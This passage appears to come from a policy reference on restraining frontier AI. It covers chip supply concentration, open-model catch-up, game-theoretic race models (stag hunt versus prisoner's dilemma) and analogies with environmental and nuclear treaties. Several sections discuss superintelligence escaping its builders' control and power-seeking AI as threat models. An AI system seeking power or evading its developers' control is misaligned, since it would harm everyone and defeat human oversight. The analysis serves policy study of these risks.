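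The supply of chips is even more concentrated. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The research group Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it can't meet demand in China. Google and AMD also design AI chips, but they and Nvidia rely mainly on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which buys its most advanced machines from one Dutch company, ASML. An agreement to control chips would therefore need the help of governments that have no frontier lab of their own.

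### Will the number stay small?

Building the best model keeps getting more expensive. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings, while Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that even the Huawei site, which has a small fraction of Colossus 2's capacity, cost about $6.4 billion. Few newcomers can afford that, so the group advancing the frontier will probably stay small for some years.

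Matching a level of capability is much cheaper than reaching it first. Mozilla finds that the best open model scores three points below the closed leader at 60 percent of the price. Open models are also useful enough to compete for paying customers. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. If a treaty aims to keep a particular dangerous ability out of circulation, only a few actors matter until someone publishes a model that has it. After that, everyone with enough chips to run the model matters, and nobody can recall the copies.

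Judging by the past, open models take two to six months to match closed ones. Mozilla's figures suggest that this gap could close. The length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about 11 months.

There are good reasons to doubt that Chinese labs will continue to keep up. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes three ways they have done so: smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The smuggling was substantial. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. In November 2026 Washington and the American labs moved against all three routes. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may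 fall behind*, reports that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months.

It is less clear whether the controls will last. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group describes two possible policies, strict enforcement and trading the controls away in a deal with China, and considers something in between more likely. Controls on Chinese developers also do little about models that are already public. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that data centers full of American chips run Chinese models for customers, which helps those models spread.

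How fast open models improve also depends on very few companies. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four key open-weight releases between February and August 2026, all from Moonshot or Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Amazon has since joined them. If these companies stopped publishing their best weights, most of the world would fall further behind, though a company that needed customers could attract them by publishing again.

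### Do followers catch up if the leaders hold back?

If a leader stops, a follower six months behind that does all its own research will draw level in six months and then pull ahead, so the leader loses its lead. A follower that can only copy will reach the leader's level and get stuck there, so the leader's restraint slows everyone down.

Real followers both copy the leaders and do their own research, and there are hints that they copy a good deal. By Parrack's estimate, a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If labs had worked independently at those speeds since early 2025, the lag would have grown by nearly six months a year. But Raschka puts the lag at 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, and at 95 days for Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Followers may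 be learning a lot from the leaders. Alternatively, the leaders' real advantage may have grown in models they haven't released, or their research may have been less than 1.9 times as fast in 2025.

Parrack concludes that the United States can slow its research and roughly keep its lead while continuing to deploy AI. On the 3.5-to-1 estimate, an American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's research effort with less than 30 percent of its own computing power. Parrack acknowledges that China could erase the lead overnight by stealing a model's weights. Distillation could also erase much of it. Anthropic has likewise argued that America and its allies should avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

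However, blocking these routes may make restraint harder. A Chinese lab that can no longer copy will fall behind at first, but it will also have to build its own research and chip supply. Once it has, it will have less reason to slow down when the Americans do.

An American company's closest rival is usually another American company. If Anthropic or OpenAI paused alone, the other could take its customers long before a Chinese lab caught up. The US government could remove the fear of losing customers this way by binding all American companies with one law. The remaining problem would be mainly between the United States and China, and concerns about relative gains are hardest to set aside when only two states are involved.

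## Is restraint in frontier AI a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma?

Suppose the American government knew that China had stopped developing more capable AI. If it would then stop too, and China would stop if it knew the same about America, the two countries are in a stag hunt and mostly need a reason to trust each other. If each would instead use the chance to pull ahead, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement will last only if cheating would leave a country worse off than complying.

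Statements from the industry don't settle whether restraint is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes a January 2026 exchange in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed. But players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer joint restraint to a joint race. It would be more informative to know whether the two men would keep developing frontier AI if everyone else had already stopped.

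### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

People who want the United States to race usually argue that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, will gain a decisive advantage over all others. Racing would win the United States that advantage if China holds back, and would be the only way to avoid Chinese domination if China races. On this argument, racing is the best choice for the United States whatever China does, and the same reasoning applies to China.

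The formal debate goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A losing team values the winner's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards the winner, so at an enmity of 1 it considers that success as bad as a disaster.

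In one case, two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Each team wins half the time and avoids disaster in half of its wins, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both had chosen full safety, each would have expected 0.5. With five teams the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent, and with two teams and an enmity of 0.5 it falls to zero.

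At an enmity of 1, a disaster is no worse for a team than a rival's victory. Much of the later disagreement is about whether rival states should see it that way.

### The case for a stag hunt

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and argue that this is a reason not to race. A rival about to lose would be tempted to attack the leader's data centres while it still could. A system able to defeat any army could also defeat the army of the state that built it, if that state lost control. Courts, voters or a legislature would find it very hard to restrain the few people who ran such a system, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it won the race.

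If these dangers are large enough, each state prefers joint restraint to racing alone. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 each for a joint race and 0 for restraint alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees at least an 11 percent chance that the other will too, compared with two thirds in the earlier stag hunt example. They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. The low threshold depends on how far they set the payoff for joint restraint above the others.

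Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how much the argument requires. Suppose American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will race, even though they know they might destroy everyone. An agreement changes their minds only if it brings the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent. If they put the chance of losing control at 1 percent, the agreement would have to bring the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 1 percent, and hardly any inspection system could do that. The outcome of the game therefore depends on how likely loss of control is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on that.

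In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from the racers' own payoffs and revise them step by step. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best people in every field.) The payoff numbers only rank the outcomes.

| After each step | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
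| A joint race is more dangerous than racers think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate the loser | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

After the first correction, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. After the second, a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but does better by racing if its rival races, so racing is still a safe choice. Joint restraint is strictly the best outcome only in the last row, where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add the benefits of cooperation, such as a lower risk of war. Someone who agreed with all their warnings about racing but expected little from cooperating with China would accept the payoffs in the third row but not the last.

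They count the danger of losing control against a joint race but not against racing alone, even though a state that races alone can lose control too. If they had counted it in both cases, racing alone would have ranked below joint restraint without any bonus for cooperation.

### Could the winner control what it built?

The case for a stag hunt depends above all on the premise that the winner might lose control of its own system, and that this would be catastrophic for the winner. The second part is hard to dispute if the system could overpower every army in the world.

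The likelihood is much less certain. Katzke and Futerman argue that a lead can be decisive only if capabilities jump too quickly for rivals to keep up, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system. Racers reply that better AI also helps safety researchers, who can study it and use it as an assistant. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI. That is a good answer unless AI assistants speed up safety work as much as everything else.

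Expert opinion doesn't settle the question. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. It also cites a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI is a large threat to human survival or that it is no threat.

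The premise of a decisive advantage is also open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues report that James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, while others think spies would soon erase any lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a state might have to be many steps ahead before it could dominate anybody. These doubts weaken the reason for racing, but they also weaken Katzke and Futerman's argument, which starts from the same premise. If people can control advanced AI and it gives its owner only a modest edge, the two countries are in ordinary economic competition, and both may prefer to keep developing it.

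The other two dangers are probably weaker deterrents. Rendall and his co-authors point out that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that neither country would lightly attack a nuclear-armed rival. They don't rule out such an attack, since the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. The leaders who decide whether to race might themselves gain power at home, so they may not see the danger to democracy as a reason to hold back.

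The answer also depends on who suffers if something goes wrong. *Humans Are More Diverse* describes a race game in which unsafe development has a higher payoff in every round, and the accumulated risk can set back only the winner.

In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a developer therefore has no safety reason to want its rival to slow down, but it would have one if a catastrophe would hit everyone.

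Finally, those who favor racing assume that the rival will race whatever happens. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this isn't certain, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. They take no stand on what a state should do if it were certain. Rendall and colleagues likewise judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The rival's likely choice could decide the outcome in a stag hunt, though it would make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma.

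### When is a catastrophe bad enough?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose whether to race or pause. The result depends on four variables: how far one state is ahead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the path to superintelligence is, and how bad it would be to lose control. They measure the last of these relative to the value of a safe victory, which they set at 1. They allow a catastrophe to be far worse than defeat, even when the winner takes everything.

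Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a state that wins while pausing has none. They chose the 15 percent by judgement, based on surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the chance of extinction are around 5 percent, but between 38 and 51 percent of respondents in one large survey gave at least a 10 percent chance to disasters of that magnitude. They also attribute all of the risk to racing, which the surveys don't establish.

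The payoffs below follow from their formulas for two evenly matched states when the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low.

| Cost of losing control | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Both race |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.31 | Trust problem |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Both pause |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is a stag hunt. In the third, pausing is better whatever the rival does. The game changes from the first to the second when a government considers a catastrophe about 1.6 units worse than defeat, and from the second to the third at about 8.9. A government that considers them equally bad therefore races.

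Within the stag hunt, the higher the cost, the less a state needs to trust its rival before pausing. At a cost of 2, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79 percent likely to pause. At a cost of 4, 31 percent is enough.

In the fourth outcome, only the laggard races. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, and the harm from a catastrophe is 2. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and wants to avoid a catastrophe. The laggard races because it has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners on safety. With that lead, only the laggard races when the harm is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Below that range both race, and above it both pause.

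The other two variables move these boundaries. If the loser still shares in the benefits, both sides pause at lower costs. More uncertainty has a similar effect because it makes cutting corners a less reliable way to win. When uncertainty doubles, the point at which evenly matched states pause whatever the other does falls from 8.9 to about 2.2.

The weakest part of the model is its definition of a pause. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, but safely, which is why each expects 0.50. A real moratorium would postpone superintelligence for both. A state that broke the moratorium would have no competitor, and at a cost of 4 it would expect 0.25 from racing. If the moratorium were worth less than 0.25 to each state, the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma.

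Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the potential harm from an AI catastrophe as high, and cite open letters, American polls and the new AI safety institutes. These are decent evidence of growing concern. But restraint becomes a stag hunt only if governments think a catastrophe would be considerably worse than losing the race, and American polls are weak evidence of how officials in Washington or Beijing would compare the two.

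### When does pacing pay more than racing?

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state chooses only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time and see each other's changes. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Each firm's capability can grow at any speed up to 1. A safety threshold, which stands for the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and the hazard is the yearly rate at which it does. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing together along the threshold.

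Suppose safety advances half as fast as the firms could (g = 0.5) and α − β is 0.05. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by about 5 percent a year, and if both pace themselves, by about 2.5 percent. Racing adds 2.5 percentage points of growth, so it pays more only if the hazard is lower than that. With a constant hazard above the threshold, the two are equally good at

**Hazard = (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025**

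or roughly a 2.5 percent chance of disaster a year.

Pacing is an equilibrium only if neither firm would gain by breaking away, which this comparison does not show. But if one firm breaks away, its rival soon sees it and speeds up too, so the real alternative to pacing is a joint race. Pacing therefore becomes an equilibrium at the same hazard of 0.025.

But racing also remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth from its own capability and gets nothing from the rival in return. If α is 0.15 and β is 0.10, this second cutoff is 0.075.

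| Hazard | What the firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.025 | Race |
| 0.025 to 0.075 | Race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects |
| Above 0.075 | Pace themselves |

The middle row is much like a stag hunt. The top row is not a prisoner's dilemma, because both firms earn more when both race than when both pace. People outside the two firms may still lose, since the model leaves out harm to them. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms took such harm into account.

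Faster safety research favours pacing. If g were 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.01 and 0.03, because racing would add less growth. Stronger rivalry would widen the range in which each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If β rose to 0.14, the firms would mostly take profits from each other, so a joint race would gain them little and the lower cutoff, above which they do better if both pace, would fall to 0.005. The upper cutoff would stay at 0.075.

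Even above the upper cutoff, the result depends on where the firms start. If their capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, they lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so under the same strategy they keep racing. This could matter a lot for real AI companies, because nobody knows where the threshold is.

### Why hidden capabilities favour racing

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and rivals may not know how good those models are. Fudenberg and Koh add a version of this to their September model by letting each firm see the other's progress only after a fixed lag. A firm that abandons restraint can then race unseen during the lag and build a lead that its rival never closes.

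Between the two cutoffs, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above, a hazard of 3 percent and a discount rate of 10 percent, the lag can be at most about 16 months. At a hazard of 5 percent, the limit is about eight years. If profits, risk and discounting all ran ten times as fast, these limits would be a tenth as long, and the 16 months would become seven weeks. With a longer lag, both firms would still prefer joint pacing to a joint race, but each would gain by cheating, so secrecy would turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

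This version assumes that a hidden model brings neither profit nor danger until the firm releases it. In reality, the firm can use the model to speed up its own research, which makes cheating more tempting. The model could also do harm before its release, which makes cheating riskier. The true limit could therefore be shorter or longer.

Armstrong and colleagues seem to find the opposite. In their two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if the teams know each other's capabilities. But their teams choose once and can't respond to each other, so knowing that a rival is close behind only gives a team a reason to cut corners. In the later model, a firm can see that its rival is still keeping to the agreement and has time to react if the rival stops. Being able to observe each other's conduct therefore helps rivals maintain restraint, though knowing each other's capabilities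 may undermine it.

Even observing conduct can make restraint less likely. *Racing to Ruin* models a race in which a firm that stops can never start again, and each firm would prefer to stop second. Faster detection reduces what a firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first. If the firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat better monitoring can therefore prevent them from both stopping early, while much better monitoring makes it possible again for both to stop early.

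### What if the two sides believe different things?

In the same paper, Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. If trust is low, both firms race until a disaster occurs. If trust is moderate, they may stop at once or race to the end. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. To outsiders, a government convinced that it can control superintelligence would look much like the type that never stops.

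Roussel and colleagues assume that losing control would harm both states equally and leave differing beliefs to later work, but their payoffs can be used to work out an example. Suppose both governments put the harm at 2, and each sees a 30 percent chance that the other puts it at 1 and will race regardless. Neither can then be more than 70 percent sure that the other will pause, and at a harm of 2 each needs to be 79 percent sure before pausing itself. Both race, although each would have paused if it had known what the other believed. If both put the harm at 4, the same doubt would not keep them from pausing, provided that each expected a like-minded rival to pause. Comparing evidence about the danger may therefore help the two governments, even before they agree on any limits.

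A real difference in beliefs is harder to deal with. If China puts the harm from racing at 1 and the United States puts it at 4, China races whatever the United States does. The United States expects this and races too. Inspectors would only confirm its distrust, so an agreement would need penalties, payments or evidence that changed Chinese minds. If the United States put the harm at 10, it would pause while China raced, and the government less worried about losing control would probably be the one to build superintelligence.

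## Do findings from environmental treaties apply to AI?

Models of an AI race show what would follow from a given set of payoffs, but nobody has measured the payoffs. Studies of environmental treaties are based on what governments did, but mostly to manage fisheries and limit sulphur and refrigerants. Their findings can apply to AI only if the patterns come from features AI shares with those problems, such as a temptation to cheat.

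### The case for applying them

Underdal defines malign problems without reference to nature. Incongruity, asymmetry and cumulative cleavages concern what the parties want, and uncertainty concerns what they know. The 2026 models of an AI race by Roussel and colleagues and by Fudenberg and Koh use much the same elements. Environmental problems also vary widely, so a finding that holds for whales, refrigerants and acid rain probably doesn't depend on the specifics of any one of them.

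Hostile states can still cooperate successfully. Young points out that leading states launched a successful regime for Antarctica at the height of the Cold War, while generally friendly states managed Atlantic tuna badly. He concludes that a regime's design often matters more than whether its problem is benign or malign. However, the Antarctic case may show only that enemies can cooperate on a fairly benign problem. When governments banned military bases there in 1959, none expected to gain much from having one, whereas frontier AI already brings its developers large gains.

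The Oslo-Seattle sample also included two non-environmental regimes, on satellite communication and nuclear weapons, so researchers could evidently apply the same coding scheme to a commercial technology and a security problem. But Breitmeier and colleagues analyse all the cases together, and two of the fourteen regimes could follow a different pattern without changing the averages much.

In 1964 governments founded Intelsat, the main organisation in satellite communication, to run a shared network. An American company, Comsat, managed the network and at first held about 61 percent of it. Other members wanted the network without permanent American control, and a new agreement in 1973 reduced Comsat's power. Miles and colleagues put satellite communication in their mixed group. The parties argued over control and contracts, but a country gained little by cutting itself off from everyone else's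 satellites. Their dispute resembles a negotiation over common technical standards for AI more than an agreement to restrain AI.

### Nuclear non-proliferation

Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to pursue disarmament and not to help others get nuclear weapons. The other members promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. In return, they can get help with nuclear power.

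*The Effectiveness of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Sauerteig 2019) describes a mixed record. Few states have nuclear weapons, tests have become rare, and South Africa, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up their weapons. But North Korea started a weapons programme while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then left and built an arsenal. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

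How good this record is depends on the no-regime counterfactual, meaning how many states would have nuclear weapons if the regime did not exist. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine had them at the start of 2026. The table applies the Oslo-Potsdam formula to the number of nuclear-armed states. The scores are illustrative and do not come from the Oslo-Seattle raters.

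| Nuclear-armed states without the regime | Score if the ideal is five | Score if the ideal is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

Scholars disagree about which column to use. Some think the regime exists only to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and that the treaty gave five states a right to keep theirs. Sauerteig rejects this view because the promise to disarm was part of the bargain. The choice of row is just as uncertain, since many countries had an ally's protection and might never have built a bomb even without the treaty.

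Much of the research on why so few states have nuclear weapons credits American pressure. Bell et al. (2023) list governments that the United States coerced or persuaded to give up nuclear programmes, including West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan. They also mention sanctions and American work with the Soviet Union to build the nonproliferation regime. *A subtle call to greatness* describes how the United States took control of the regime at the 1995 conference where members made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. This fits the Oslo-Seattle finding that powerful pushers help most when a problem is malign.

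But the pushers, Washington and Moscow, were mainly restraining other countries. Their interests converged on limiting the number of nuclear-armed states, but they were much slower to restrain themselves. The world's stock of warheads kept growing until 1986, eighteen years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, and fell steeply only around the end of the Cold War. An American-Chinese agreement to keep dangerous AI away from everyone else would resemble the more successful, non-proliferation half of this regime, while an agreement to limit their own frontier models would resemble the disarmament half.

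Both halves of nuclear arms control have come under strain. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that international inspectors had been monitoring, and Iran then restricted the inspectors' access. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. But no other country had acquired nuclear weapons in the two decades after North Korea's first test in 2006.

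### When one betrayal is enough

Some security scholars doubted from the start that regimes would work as well for security as for other issues. In *Security regimes* (1982), Jervis argued that they are harder to establish than economic ones because security is often competitive, mistakes are hard to recover from, and a state can't easily tell how much security it has or needs. Lipson, in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* (1984), likewise stressed the danger of betrayal. A state that keeps a trade agreement while its partner cheats loses some money and can retaliate the next year, but a state that disarms while its rival cheats may not get the chance to retaliate.

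The repeated prisoner's dilemma from earlier shows how much this matters. Each side gets 4 a round from joint restraint, 5 from cheating alone and 2 if both defect. If the victim can always retaliate, restraint lasts as long as each side values the next round at a third or more of the present one. Now suppose cheating has a chance q of being decisive, so that the cheater gets 5 in every later round too. The value each side places on the next round, d, then has to satisfy

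**d ≥ 1 ÷ (3 × (1 − q))**

If q, the chance that cheating is decisive, is one half, then d, the measure of patience, must be at least two thirds. If q is two thirds or more, no amount of patience is enough.

In the fisheries example, q is close to zero because the other fleet can always fish harder next season. For AI, q depends on whether a lead could become a decisive advantage, which researchers who model AI races dispute. If a lead brings only a modest edge that rivals can erase within months, Jervis and Lipson's objection is much weaker, and evidence from trade and the environment becomes more relevant.

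Jervis thought security regimes were possible. His example of one that worked is the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers restrained themselves after 1815 because they expected the others to do the same. They had just come out of more than two decades of war, so they knew from experience how destructive unrestrained rivalry could be.

### Speed and private companies

Environmental regimes often start weak and improve as governments learn. The Mediterranean countries took 17 years to go from their first protocol on land-based pollution to more specific limits and deadlines. Even the ozone regime took two and a half years to go from a framework convention without limits to the first limits on CFCs. By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that leading closed AI models can complete doubles about every five and a half months. At that pace, it would grow more than fortyfold in two and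 a half years.

Scientific findings about AI also go out of date faster. Findings from 1980 about sulphur and lakes were still true in 1990, but a safety test of one AI model may reveal little about its successor. Governments could respond by writing rules that adjust automatically, or by giving a technical body the power to update them. The ozone treaty's expert panels show that regular updating is possible, though on a timescale of years. Nuclear inspections also improved slowly. Inspectors discovered the extent of Iraq's secret programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, and governments did not approve a stronger model agreement for inspections until 1997.

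Private ownership of AI companies is a less serious objection than it first appears. Breitmeier and colleagues say that both databases consist of regimes whose members are states, and they recommend studying private arrangements as well. But many of those regimes worked by getting governments to regulate companies, such as CFC makers and tanker owners. A government that wants to limit its AI companies can also do so by law.

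The harder problem is that companies control much of the evidence. DuPont also knew more than governments did about its substitutes, but scientists could measure CFCs in the air without its permission, which is how they later detected hidden production in China. An AI model that a company uses only internally leaves no such trace, and although outsiders may be able to see the data centre, they can't see what the model can do.

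Treaties vary widely in how they monitor compliance. Dai contrasts the non-proliferation regime, whose own inspectors carry out routine and special inspections, with most human rights treaties. Findings about regimes where outsiders could check compliance would apply poorly to an AI agreement whose only evidence was companies' own reports.

### Where the theory fits poorly

Breitmeier and his co-authors warn that policy areas differ in ways that may limit how widely regime theory applies. Collective-action models, which start from the conflict between individual and joint interests, have a fairly strong record on the environment and trade but seem much less useful for human rights.

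One likely reason is that human rights treaties involve little reciprocity. If one government tortures prisoners, others don't retaliate by torturing their own. Rivals in AI have a strong reason to respond to each other because they fear falling behind, so AI is closer to trade than to human rights in this respect. The comparison with human rights fits better if an AI treaty covers how governments use AI on their own citizens.

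The models also do poorly where malignancy is low. If fear of a shared catastrophe made restraint of AI a fairly benign problem, governments would have less use for the databases' findings on power and voting rules. They would need to know more about how governments build trust and form habits of compliance, which the models mostly leave out.

### Does a shared catastrophe make AI easier?

Someone who cheats in a fishery damages the stock but still gains overall, whereas a developer that loses control of a dangerous AI system could be among its victims. A country that started a nuclear war could also have been among its victims. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* that cooperation is more likely when failing to cooperate would do great harm to both sides.

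The betrayal example can include this possibility. Suppose cheating has an 80 percent chance of being decisive, which would normally rule out restraint, but a winner may lose control of its system, in which case both sides get 0 from then on.

| Chance that the winner loses control | How much each side must value the next round, as a share of this one |
|---|---|
| 0% | No value below 100% is enough |
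| 10% | No value below 100% is enough |
| 20% | 71% |
| 50% | 38% |

A large enough shared danger can therefore outweigh the danger of betrayal. Two fairly patient rivals who put the risk of disaster at 20 percent could keep an agreement that would collapse if they put it at 10 percent. The payoffs are invented, but the example shows why security problems aren't always harder than environmental ones. One country's extra emissions cause only a small part of the climate damage that country suffers, whereas a single AI developer's decision might cause the whole disaster, which gives the developer a selfish reason to be careful.

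The reply works only if leaders believe in the danger. The Concert's members had lived through a catastrophe, and American and Soviet leaders had seen Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis. Governments considering AI restraint would have to act on forecasts, which they and their advisers disagree about.

### Which findings carry over?

The finding about shared knowledge probably applies best to AI, because the likely reasons for it are not specific to the environment. For example, shared knowledge probably makes it harder for reluctant governments to use doubt as an excuse. In the previous section's example, two governments raced only because neither knew how much the other feared losing control.

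The combination of malignancy and uncertainty should matter for AI for the same reasons. If AI restraint is both malign and poorly understood, it belongs to the group of problems on which the regimes in the Oslo-Seattle project did worst.

Governments may struggle to reduce the uncertainty, because AI evidence can be harder to share than environmental evidence. Measurements of radioactive fallout helped build support for the 1963 test ban without revealing how to make a bomb. A convincing demonstration that an AI system can break into secure networks may also show others how to do it. Governments might therefore need to share results while keeping the methods secret, which gives a suspicious rival less reason to believe them.

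Findings about particular rules carry over less well. Mitchell warns that a design that works under one set of conditions may fail or even do harm under another. For example, he says joint environmental monitoring may contribute a lot to agreements among industrialised states but much less among developing ones. Trade restrictions worked against CFCs partly because customs officers could inspect a refrigerator, whereas a copied AI model would be much harder to stop at a border.

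Average effectiveness scores are also a poor guide. Lakes get most of the benefit if nine tenths of a region's power stations cut their sulphur. But restraint by nine of ten AI developers may achieve nothing if the tenth builds an uncontrollable system, which economists call a weakest-link problem. An agreement that scored 0.7 on acid rain could therefore be a disaster if the same share of AI developers complied.

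The numerical odds apply least well to AI. Underdal's best-case odds of success, 19 to 1, are 152 times better than his worst-case odds of 1 to 8. If the same ratio held for AI but the worst-case odds were 1 to 50, the best-case odds would be about 3 to 1, a 75 percent chance of success instead of 95 percent. Nobody knows the actual worst-case odds for AI, because no agreement to restrain frontier models has lasted long enough for anyone to estimate them.

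## How malign is the problem of restraining frontier AI?

Restraint could mean anything from a phone call after an AI accident to a worldwide halt in development. Since these ask very different things of a country, a single score for "AI restraint" would be misleading. It makes more sense to score four forms separately:

- sharing incident reports, so that each government hears from the other about serious AI accidents and near misses
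- safeguards against misuse, which keep criminals, terrorists and other third parties from doing harm with powerful models
- human control of military decisions that involve AI
- limits on training more capable systems, from a slower pace to a complete halt

The Oslo-Seattle coders rated problems from 1 (predominantly benign) to 4 (strongly malign). The table rates six features on the same scale, and a higher number always means the feature makes cooperation harder. So a 4 for observability means that outsiders could hardly ever detect a violation, and a 4 for power means that the laggards control the activity.

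| Feature | Incident reports | Misuse safeguards | Human control of military decisions | Limits on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incongruity | 1–2 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 3–4 |
| Asymmetry | 2–3 | 3–4 | 2–3 | 3–4 |
| Cumulative cleavages | 2–3 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| Uncertainty | 2–3 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 3–4 |
| Observability | 2–4 | 1–3 | 3–4 | 2–4 |
| Power of pushers and laggards | 1–2 | 2–3 | 1–2 | 3–4 |

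The coding is original to this reference, and another coder could reasonably differ by a point on most rows. It treats the American and Chinese governments as the parties, and counts companies where they control the activity. Like the Oslo-Seattle coding, it rates interests as the parties themselves seem to see them, based on their public statements and actions.

### Sharing incident reports

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that China preferred technical discussions to political ones. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes a first round in September, just before Xi visited Washington. At the Washington summit, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI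 incidents. Their published texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and Beijing calls it AI.

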